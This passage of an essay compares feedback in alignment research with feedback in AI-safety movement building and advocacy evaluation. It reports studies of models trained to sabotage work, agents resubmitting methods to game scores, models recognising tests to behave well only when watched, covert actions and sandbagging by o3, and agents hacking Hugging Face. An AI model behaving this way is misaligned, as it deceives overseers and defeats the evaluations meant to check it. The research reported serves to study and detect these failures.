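*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a procedure that Anthropic uses before releasing its models. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result about 3% of the time.

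The AI agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but the averages obscured it because all five models misbehaved in various ways. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Anthropic therefore learned within two hours that its summary figures had missed important evidence. The test was easy, though, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

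Other methods from 2026 require the auditor to start with more information. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three aims, including promoting an invented brand of mousse, in each of two models. In all six runs, its method ranked first the feature of the model's activations connected with the planted aim. But the method compared transcripts chosen to bring out the aim with transcripts that weren't, and an auditor who didn't know the aim would have to guess which to use. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and its rates of false alarms and missed flaws are still unknown.

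### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can sometimes get ground truth about natural behaviour too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the numbers would run from 2 to 9, when they actually run from 2 to 11. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code were misleading the model. When it changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation like this costs $1–2.

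Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three interpretability tools. They showed another AI a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted flaws. The result was the same with different AIs making the predictions, and after a night of automated attempts to find better instructions for each tool.

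Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced one of the three tools, which translates activations into readable text, in May 2026. In an auditing game, an auditor with this tool found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it. The less favourable test in August doesn't contradict that result, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden motivation, but it is a good reason not to assume that the tool helps with everything. Karvonen was also the lead author of the paper that introduced another of the three tools, so he was publishing a disappointing result about his own work.

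### Ten alignment failures in 48 hours

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a complete feedback loop. They asked AI agents to invent training methods that would reduce ten faults in small AI models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
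- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, which here means making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score, and tried again. The agents could see each other's results.

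The score came from three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each fault. For benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then combined the $n$ benchmarks with a geometric mean:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

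If the untrained model scores 40% on a benchmark and the trained one scores 85%, the method has closed 75% of the gap between the untrained score and 100%. If it closes only 12% of the gap on a second benchmark, its overall score is 30%, or zero if it makes no progress there. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

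For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost every fault when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### Why the 28 researchers weren't a fair comparison

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

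The agents were also cheap. Five of them, at about $4 an hour each, cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the cost of the processors that train the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If chance moved each score by about 3 points (an invented figure), the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would look about 3 points better. Luck of that size couldn't explain the gap on deception, but it could explain a narrow win. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine,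 not as a direct comparison.

The same flaw makes the study relevant to the feedback-loop argument. Because the agents had feedback and the researchers didn't, feedback may account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents improve them. The results were about as good as in 30 runs where the agents chose their own starting point, so the starting point seems to have mattered less than the chance to keep testing. To find out how much less, someone would have to let the human researchers see their scores and try again.

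### What had to be measurable

For the feedback loop to work, Chen and colleagues needed several benchmarks that tested for each fault in different ways, as well as one they could keep hidden. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. The researchers also needed to measure the abilities that a method might damage, because a model that refused every request would be safe from jailbreaks but useless.

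The researchers also had to check whether the agents cheated. One AI monitor read the code before each run to make sure it didn't use test data or copy a stronger model. Another looked for cheating afterwards and caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

Speed also mattered. An organiser who tried 150 versions of a course one after another, waiting six months after each to see who found a job, would need 75 years. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be slow in parts of alignment research too, because some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

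Anthropic first published the study on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader title that leaves out the important qualification "well-characterized". Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had also reported success in March with an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak, all of which researchers can already measure. An agent can't work towards fixing a problem unless someone has written a test for it.

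Researchers can sometimes turn a conceptual question into a measurable one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model can stand in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. If the tasks have known answers, researchers can score each method immediately. The score doesn't measure whether a weak model is a good substitute for a person, so researchers still have to judge that themselves.

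Errors can last where no such substitute exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to check. A safety case could contain a serious mistake and still convince both humans and AI systems, leaving the developers confident that they had succeeded. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Mathematical proofs are easier to check, but a correct proof can still rest on an assumption that doesn't apply to real AI systems.

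### How the work compares

Evaluations of ordinary models can also produce useful corrections quickly. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic applied its activation-reading tool to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, it found signs of such recognition 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in real use. Some of the tool's output is made up, so these figures are rough.

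In the table, an asterisk marks an entry that is a judgement, with no direct evidence behind it.

| Work | Delay | Noise | Validity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on current models | Hours | Low with repeated runs, but the best of many scores is inflated | Good: gains held on a hidden test for all ten faults | Clear: an untrained copy for comparison |
| Interpretability | Hours for one test*, three months for a claim about a tool | Low: 30 responses to each prompt | Mixed: tools helped with planted flaws but not natural behaviour | Clear: results with and without the tool |
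| Evaluations | Two hours to several weeks | Moderate: averages hid two of three saboteurs | Uncertain: models may recognise tests | Clear for planted flaws, weaker otherwise* |
| Conceptual and mathematical work | Days for a faulty proof*, years or never for a wrong assumption* | High when experts have to judge it* | Often unknown* | Weak: ideas affect later work indirectly* |
| Introductory course | Six months or more for jobs | High: about 170 people per group to detect a 15-point effect | Unknown for the value of later research | Weak: no comparison groups among 17 programmes |
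| Conference | Six months in the Australian study | High: that study had a 23% chance of detecting a modest effect | Unknown* | Weak: attendees differed from the start |
| Public campaign | Days for signatures*, years for a law* | High: few similar campaigns to compare* | Unknown* | Very weak: news and other campaigns interfere* |

The validity column uses an easier standard for research than for movement building. For the three kinds of research that test models, the standard is whether a result on one test carries over to other tests or to natural behaviour. For the course, it is whether jobs lead to valuable research, which is a much later outcome. The other columns don't have this problem, and they show a large advantage for experiments. For example, a researcher can repeat a run the next day with a fresh copy of the model, but an organiser can't repeat a conference with the same people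 without their remembering the first one.

Some alignment researchers can find and correct their errors within days or weeks. They check whether a training method makes a known fault rarer in a current model, on tests they didn't train for, without a measurable loss of other abilities. Passing this check doesn't settle whether the method makes AI safer. Researchers who propose a mistaken theory of how to supervise more capable systems may wait years to discover the mistake, much as the organiser of a course may wait years to learn whether it worked.

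## Does fast feedback in alignment research show whether AI is safer?

The last reply to the feedback-loop argument is that alignment researchers depend on proxies too. A test result that arrives within hours may be weak evidence of whether a future system will be safe, just as a workshop's sign-ups may be weak evidence of what research its participants will go on to do. For example, researchers working on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can read, spent well over a year improving the scores they used to judge the method before many of them checked whether it was useful.

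### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little by reading them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that turns the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers call each entry a latent and hope it stands for a single concept, such as a question mark or a request for something dangerous.

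If $x$ is the original list and $f(x)$ the longer one, a basic version computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat x = W_2 f(x) + b_2$$

and its training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the original list, and the second penalises using many latents at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

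Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by the same two measures, reconstruction accuracy and the number of active latents, which a computer can calculate without human judgment. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported a "Pareto improvement" in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In this field, that means more accurate reconstruction for a given number of active latents. They worked at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team then mainly aimed to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and scale them to larger models.

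Neither measure shows whether the latents match the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Researchers can also have an AI write an explanation of each latent and check how well the explanation predicts when the latent is active. But Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the average of these scores can mislead. An autoencoder with 100,000 latents would look about 96% readable if 96,000 of them each responded to one particular pair of words, even if the other 4,000 did nearly all the reconstruction and made no sense to anyone. Most of the latents active on an ordinary sentence would then be unreadable.

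Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later got around the lack of ground truth by creating artificial data whose true features they knew. They found that three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

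### Detecting harmful requests

In early 2025, Smith and colleagues reported on using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants to cause harm, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. The team included Rohin Shah, who had warned movement builders about chains of metrics nine years earlier. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen.

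For comparison, the team used a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The autoencoder's detectors used only one latent or a few. The team expected these simpler detectors to avoid relying on accidental patterns in the training examples and so to work better on new jailbreaks.

The linear probe instead handled new kinds of prompts better than the detectors built from autoencoder latents. It scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one at least 99.9% of the time, even with the new jailbreaks. Detectors with a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Those with about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

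The team also ran a linear probe on the model's activity after an autoencoder had reconstructed it. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, where it would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 1 time in 20. The reconstruction evidently lost some information the probe needed, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have hidden this.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found something similar on a much wider range of tasks. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes tests on 113 datasets in which newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores but weren't significantly better at the tasks. Combining information from every word in a text raised the share of datasets on which sparse autoencoders won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the researchers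 gave the competing method the same information. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but kept finding that the advantage disappeared when they tried harder to build a good alternative.

The DeepMind team responded by deprioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had already helped the team spot a flaw in its own data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking for question marks. The team corrected flaws like this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

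### How long the error lasted

The reconstruction measure guided much of this research for about a year and a half after sparse autoencoders became popular in late 2023. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concluded that the team could have progressed much faster. In the first six months, the team had learned little about whether the method could make a model's activity readable. More reconstruction scores wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful.

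The useful feedback took much longer than the experiments. A team could measure reconstruction as soon as training finished, but many months passed before anyone ran the comparison that changed the DeepMind team's mind. That is still faster than 80,000 Hours, which apparently took about six years to discover that it was overestimating its influence on careers. Once the DeepMind team chose a practical task, it had everything it needed to run the test, whereas 80,000 Hours had to wait for people's careers to develop.

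Sam Marks, who led the auditing study in which teams searched for a planted aim, objected to the new test, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few readable concepts, not whether the autoencoder had found the right ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed priorities because of several failures, including failed attempts to make models forget information, and because there were few convincing successes. That makes the decision reasonable, but it doesn't answer Marks's objection to this test.

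One of the other failures now looks less conclusive. An earlier study had found that autoencoders were poor at steering, or changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose the descriptions of the latents differently, and autoencoders then matched the fine-tuning method that had beaten them, so part of the problem had been the labels people attached to the latents. Researchers may therefore have overcorrected, but they can find out in the same way, by testing autoencoders against alternatives.

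### Should tasks replace understanding?

The DeepMind team now recommends that researchers choose a specific goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a task on current models that measures progress towards it. If the goal is to discover hidden aims in future systems, the task might be to find an aim that somebody planted in a current one. For open-ended work, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. It also warns that people can optimise a task until it no longer measures what they care about (Goodhart's law). A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a test but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

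*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but finds that danger throughout it, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pursuing better scores will displace attempts to understand models. The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports both worries, since reconstruction was also a score that people found easy to improve. But that history is hardly a reason to go back to judging the method by reconstruction.

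An OpenAI researcher makes a stronger case for the older aim of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post argues that a deep explanation of why a safety method works is more likely to remain useful when AI systems change. It also claims that researchers can get good feedback on this work. For example, they can identify the small part of a network they think produces a behaviour, replace the activity everywhere else with averages, and check whether the behaviour survives. Researchers once needed over two dozen large components to explain a behaviour. They can now explain one of similar complexity with about six much smaller components, though in a network trained to be easier to understand.

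The post admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Such a measure may be very valid, but researchers can't use it to tell which of two methods is better, so they use weaker measures in the meantime. BlueDot Impact similarly judged advertisements by clicks instead of waiting for enough good applicants. One commenter doubted that anyone could ever fully understand a large model, given how much detail about the world it contains.

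### Models that recognise tests

A measure can also become less reliable because the model has changed. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

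The 8% figure has its own weakness, because the alteration might have caused some misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think that happened here, but anyone who tried many alterations and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour would probably fool themselves.

OpenAI and Apollo Research found the same problem when they tried to train models not to act covertly, for instance by lying or secretly sabotaging work. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests. But the share of cases in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Further experiments showed that recognizing an evaluation caused o3 to behave better.

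A separate OpenAI training run, with no safety training at all, raised the share of cases in which a model mentioned being evaluated from 2.0% to 20.6%. This matters because the measured rate of misbehaviour, $m$, is an average over tests the model recognises and tests it doesn't:

$$m = (1-a)\,m_0 + a\,m_1$$

Here $a$ is the share of tests the model recognises, $m_0$ is its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and $m_1$ is the rate when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognises 2.0% of tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, an apparent improvement of about a fifth, although the model behaves no better when it doesn't recognise the test. If it recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 1%.

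However, o3's written recognition of tests rose by only 2.2 percentage points, while its covert actions fell by 12.6 points, so written recognition can't explain most of the improvement. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every additional case it recognised, more than 10 points of the fall would be unexplained. That remainder could be a real improvement, or o3 could have recognised tests without writing it down, and the percentages don't show which.

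Later work makes the problem look broader. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, says that the run that reached 20.6% was part of o3's original training, and that newer runs show similar trends. It studies a wider habit, in which models reason about how somebody might grade or monitor them. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, this reasoning fell from 54.9% of cases late in the run to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the reasoning.

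In another test, which gives a model an incentive to underperform deliberately, the same reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. So researchers can't apply a fixed correction for models that think about being tested. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the ordinary training of leading models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Fellowships have a similar problem when applicants work out which answers the selectors want, but they don't usually train applicants on repeated interviews beforehand.

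Tests for early warning signs may not help much either. A research note listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organisation's tests for precursors of scheming (secretly pursuing the wrong goals) had "limited predictive power" for its tests of scheming itself. Even the tests of scheming don't show how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

### When there is no experiment to run

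The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs from conceptual research, which they have to evaluate largely by thinking about whether the arguments are right. An experiment on current models can sometimes test part of an argument, but people still have to judge whether the result will apply to a system that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith thinks experimental research is easier to evaluate, and hopes that automating it first would help people with conceptual research.

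Experienced researchers disagree about whether whole areas of AI safety work are useful. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo wrote that only two parts of the field seemed robustly good to him: interpretability that aims to explain how networks work, and the mathematical study of intelligent agents. He was unsure whether model evaluations, training on human feedback and almost all governance work were good, bad or neutral overall. Shah replied that several practical approaches, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe. He accepted that any reasonable part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expected the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

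Experts disagree partly about how hard alignment is and whether practical improvements accumulate. Tests of current models can't easily settle either question, so an organiser who asks two experts which research is useful could get opposite answers.

Even ordinary research papers are hard to judge. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. If each had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35%, so they did better than chance, but not hugely better. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

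Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were cited. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, but reviewers' scores don't reliably predict a paper's influence.

Most of these papers contained experiments or proofs that reviewers could examine, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to agree more about conceptual alignment work. Anthropic's researchers agreed more often, 83% of the time, when comparing pairs of safety proposals, but they work for the same company and may share mistaken assumptions. Researchers who want recognition also have a reason to choose questions whose answers reviewers can check, which may leave fewer people working on the harder questions.

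### Failures that nobody can argue away

The best reply to these objections is that experiments can still produce results that researchers didn't want. The researchers who hoped that sparse autoencoders would do best reported that a simple linear probe did better. Anthropic couldn't treat 0% misbehaviour as success once it had evidence that the model recognised its tests. In both cases the original measure was poor, but researchers could build another within the same project or field. Movement builders seem to have found such checks much harder to arrange, since the published results of 17 talent programmes include no comparison groups.

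AI systems also fail outside planned tests. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, people could see that something had gone wrong without a theory of alignment. Ordinary use also supplies evidence before any harm occurs. OpenAI checked samples of recent activity and confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The two rates aren't comparable because the models differ, but they show that the behaviour also occurs outside artificial tests.

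A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence that a system is safe than an incident is that it is unsafe. If someone inspects 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 3,000 cases in 10 million conversations. A model that behaves well with today's abilities and opportunities also may not do so with greater ones.

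### Does this rescue movement building?

Poor feedback in alignment research doesn't improve the feedback that movement builders get. If a fellowship can't tell whether it changed anyone's career, it isn't helped by its graduates being unable to tell whether their research reduces risk. But the reply shows that the last premise of the feedback-loop argument is too broad. Some alignment research gets much better feedback on whether a method works on a particular task, but neither researchers nor movement builders get good feedback on whether the world is safer.

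Recruiters also depend on the researchers being right. Suppose a programme placed ten people in sparse autoencoder research in early 2024. It would have counted ten successes, and would still have counted ten after the disappointing results of 2025 if all ten still worked in AI safety. Better tracking of alumni would have made that count more reliable, but it wouldn't have shown whether their work was useful.

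This extra uncertainty can matter a lot or a little. Suppose that one standard deviation of uncertainty about the value of a researcher's work is a factor of 10, and that the equivalent for the number of researchers a programme adds is a factor of 3. If the two are independent and roughly follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

$$\exp\left(\sqrt{(\ln 10)^2 + (\ln 3)^2}\right) \approx 13$$

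The recruiter is only slightly more uncertain than the researcher. If the value of the research were uncertain only by a factor of 2, the recruiter's combined factor would be 3.7, almost twice the researcher's. All these factors are invented. So the worse the feedback on how useful the research is, the weaker the argument that movement building is especially uncertain.

A recruiter may have an advantage over someone committed to a single line of research. If graduates work on ten different approaches, one mistaken approach wastes only part of the programme's effort. People can also change direction, as the DeepMind team did. The team says many of its skills transferred to its new projects. Kantamneni and Engels did their work as part of MATS, so that programme helped produce the evidence against a popular method as well as people who could use it.

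Spreading graduates across approaches doesn't protect a programme from errors the approaches share. If models increasingly recognise tests, every approach that relies on their behaviour in tests becomes harder to trust at the same time. Spreading graduates out also doesn't help if a whole area of research makes things worse. If there is a 10% chance of that, doubling the number of people in the area leaves the chance at 10% but could roughly double the harm.

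## Can methods for evaluating advocacy be used on movement building?

For decades, charitable foundations have paid for campaigns to change laws, and they face many of the same problems as movement builders. A campaign can take twenty years, most campaigns fail, and when one succeeds, many organisations claim the credit. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt argued that funders might do better to evaluate the organisations that run campaigns instead of the individual campaigns.

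### Judging the advocates

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform won a law in 2010 after working for decades, spending hundreds of millions of dollars, settling the technical details in advance and bringing potential opponents into the discussions. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions also campaigned for more than a decade, united many well-funded groups behind one plan and won over large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, the health campaign's success is not good evidence that other advocates should copy its tactics.

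They also distrust interim goals, such as a target number of co-sponsors for a bill. A small reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early victory may alert the opposition. Successful tactics also lose their effect. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it.

Teles and Schmitt therefore recommend that funders spread their money over many bets, judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and look for organisations that adapt well and have real influence. Grant officers should follow the politics closely, read what their grantees write, and notice what an organisation does for others. For example, the Center for American Progress and the magazine *The American Prospect* train young activists and writers, then regularly lose them to more prominent employers. A funder that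 judged these organisations by staff retention would penalise them for some of their most useful work, which is essentially movement building.

One objection is that this approach rewards reputation. Teles and Schmitt admit that rivals judge each other too harshly, that friends judge each other too generously, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. They still think insiders usually form reasonably accurate opinions of one another. But a grant pays for staff and meetings that make an organisation better connected, so a funder that backs well-connected organisations may mistake the effect of its own grant for evidence that it chose well. The approach could also put unusual organisations at a disadvantage. MoveOn.org met years of scepticism because it relied on small, repeated actions by its members, yet it became one of the most effective American advocacy groups.

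Relying on trained judgement has a more basic problem. As Kahneman and Klein argued, people acquire it only where they get valid cues, and Teles and Schmitt describe advocacy as a field where people can hardly ever establish what caused what. Teles and Schmitt's reasons for doubting formal evaluation are therefore also reasons to doubt that grant officers can acquire good judgement.

Looking at a funder's whole portfolio helps only if the portfolio is large. A foundation that backs 20 campaigns, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one victory. If its staff were good enough to find campaigns with a 10% chance, that figure would be 88%, so one famous success is weak evidence of their skill. The foundation would need to back about 180 campaigns to show reliably that its staff were choosing ones with a 10% chance rather than a 5% chance.

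Other evaluators think formal methods can do more. One reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agrees that advocacy is hard to evaluate, but points out that evaluators can use methods other than randomised trials. They can help advocates state their assumptions at the start and check later which were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the same publication, describes a framework for rating a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. A funder that wrote down such ratings in advance could eventually check whether highly rated campaigns succeeded more often. If it also recorded its staff's intuitions, it could compare how well the two predicted success.

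### Finding out what changed, and why

Outcome harvesting starts with changes that have already happened and works backwards. Ricardo Wilson-Grau and Heather Britt set it out in a 2012 guide for the Ford Foundation. After agreeing with the funder on what they want to know, the evaluator searches reports and drafts short descriptions of who changed what, when, and how the campaign might have helped. The advocates correct these descriptions and add others, and independent people who know about the changes confirm or dispute them. The evaluator then interprets the results and helps the funder use them. The World Bank published ten pilot cases of the method in 2014.

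Evaluators can use this method to find results that nobody planned, so it suits campaigns that change direction. But if they collect only changes, they are likely to miss the meetings that led nowhere, much as a survey of successful researchers misses the people who gave up.

The bellwether method measures whether an issue has moved up the political agenda. The Harvard Family Research Project developed it while evaluating a foundation's efforts to expand preschool education in California. The evaluator interviews journalists, political staff, business leaders and other influential people whose jobs require them to follow many issues. At least half of them should have no special connection with the issue being evaluated. The interviewees know the interview is about public policy, but not which issue the evaluator cares about. The evaluator first asks which issues are getting attention, and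 brings up the one being evaluated only later.

Hiding the topic from interviewees reduces the kind of flattery that may have raised Open Philanthropy's ranking in its own 2020 survey. Repeating the interviews a few years later can show whether the issue has become more prominent, but not which campaign, if any, was responsible.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed in 2001, tries to answer that question. It has six steps:

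1. Decide exactly which result the campaign might have contributed to, and how much proof the decision requires.
2. Write down how the campaign was supposed to produce the result, along with the assumptions and other possible causes.
3. Collect the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write an account of the contribution and identify its weakest points.
5. Look for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the account, and repeat if necessary.

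In a campaign to regulate AI, briefings might lead to signatures, the signatures to a debate, and the debate to a minister's decision. An evaluator who had attendance records for every briefing but no evidence about the minister's decision would use the fifth step to look for some. A well-organised account can persuade people without being true, especially if its author works for the campaign and gives other possible causes of the decision only a sentence each.

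### What one document is worth

Process tracing makes the comparison with rival causes more explicit. The evaluator asks what evidence each explanation predicts, then looks for it. A "hoop test" looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the campaign mattered, so its absence counts heavily against the claim that it did. For example, a minister can't have acted on a report that reached nobody in government. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would hardly ever exist unless the campaign mattered, such as a private memo that names the report as the reason for the decision. Finding one strongly supports the claim, but failing to find one may mean little.

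Suppose an evaluator begins with a 30% probability that a campaign contributed to a decision. The evaluator then finds an internal document that repeats one of the campaign's arguments. Such a document would turn up 60% of the time if the campaign had contributed and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, with $C$ for contribution and $E$ for the document:

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.72$$

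In 100 cases like this, the campaign would have contributed to 30, and 18 of those would have the document. It would have made no difference in the other 70, but 7 of those would have the document anyway. So the campaign would have contributed to 18 of the 25 cases with the document, or 72%.

All three inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table keeps the 60% fixed and varies the other two.

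| Starting probability | Document turns up 2% of the time without a contribution | 10% of the time | 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 40% | 18% |
| 30% | 93% | 72% | 46% |
| 50% | 97% | 86% | 67% |

A sceptic and a supporter could read the same document and end up 18% and 97% confident that the campaign influenced the decision. The difference often depends most on how likely the document was to appear without the campaign. If five other groups and two newspapers were making the same argument, that probability may be closer to 30% than to 2%. The evaluator could estimate it better by looking at decisions the campaign certainly didn't influence and counting how often similar documents appear.

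Evaluators should also write down their guesses before they search. With the same numbers, a thorough search that fails to find the document reduces the probability from 30% to 16%. Someone who counts documents in the campaign's favour but ignores failed searches will nearly always conclude that the campaign worked. Counting copies as independent evidence causes a similar error. Two independent documents would raise the probability to 94%, but if one adviser pasted the second from the first, the probability should stay at 72%.

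In a 2017 paper, Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce applied this approach using Oxfam's evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Evaluators can investigate a case like that because they can find documents, as well as officials and campaigners who don't all have the same reasons to exaggerate.

The 72% is the probability that the campaign played some part in the decision, which could be anything from changing the outcome to improving one paragraph. Even if the figure is reliable, it isn't the campaign's share of the credit. Several campaigns could each have a high probability of having contributed, and all of those probabilities could be right, just as five organisations all helped Alice in Shah's example. A funder comparing grants would still have to estimate how much later, or in what weaker form, the decision would have come without each campaign.

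### How ControlAI gets signatures

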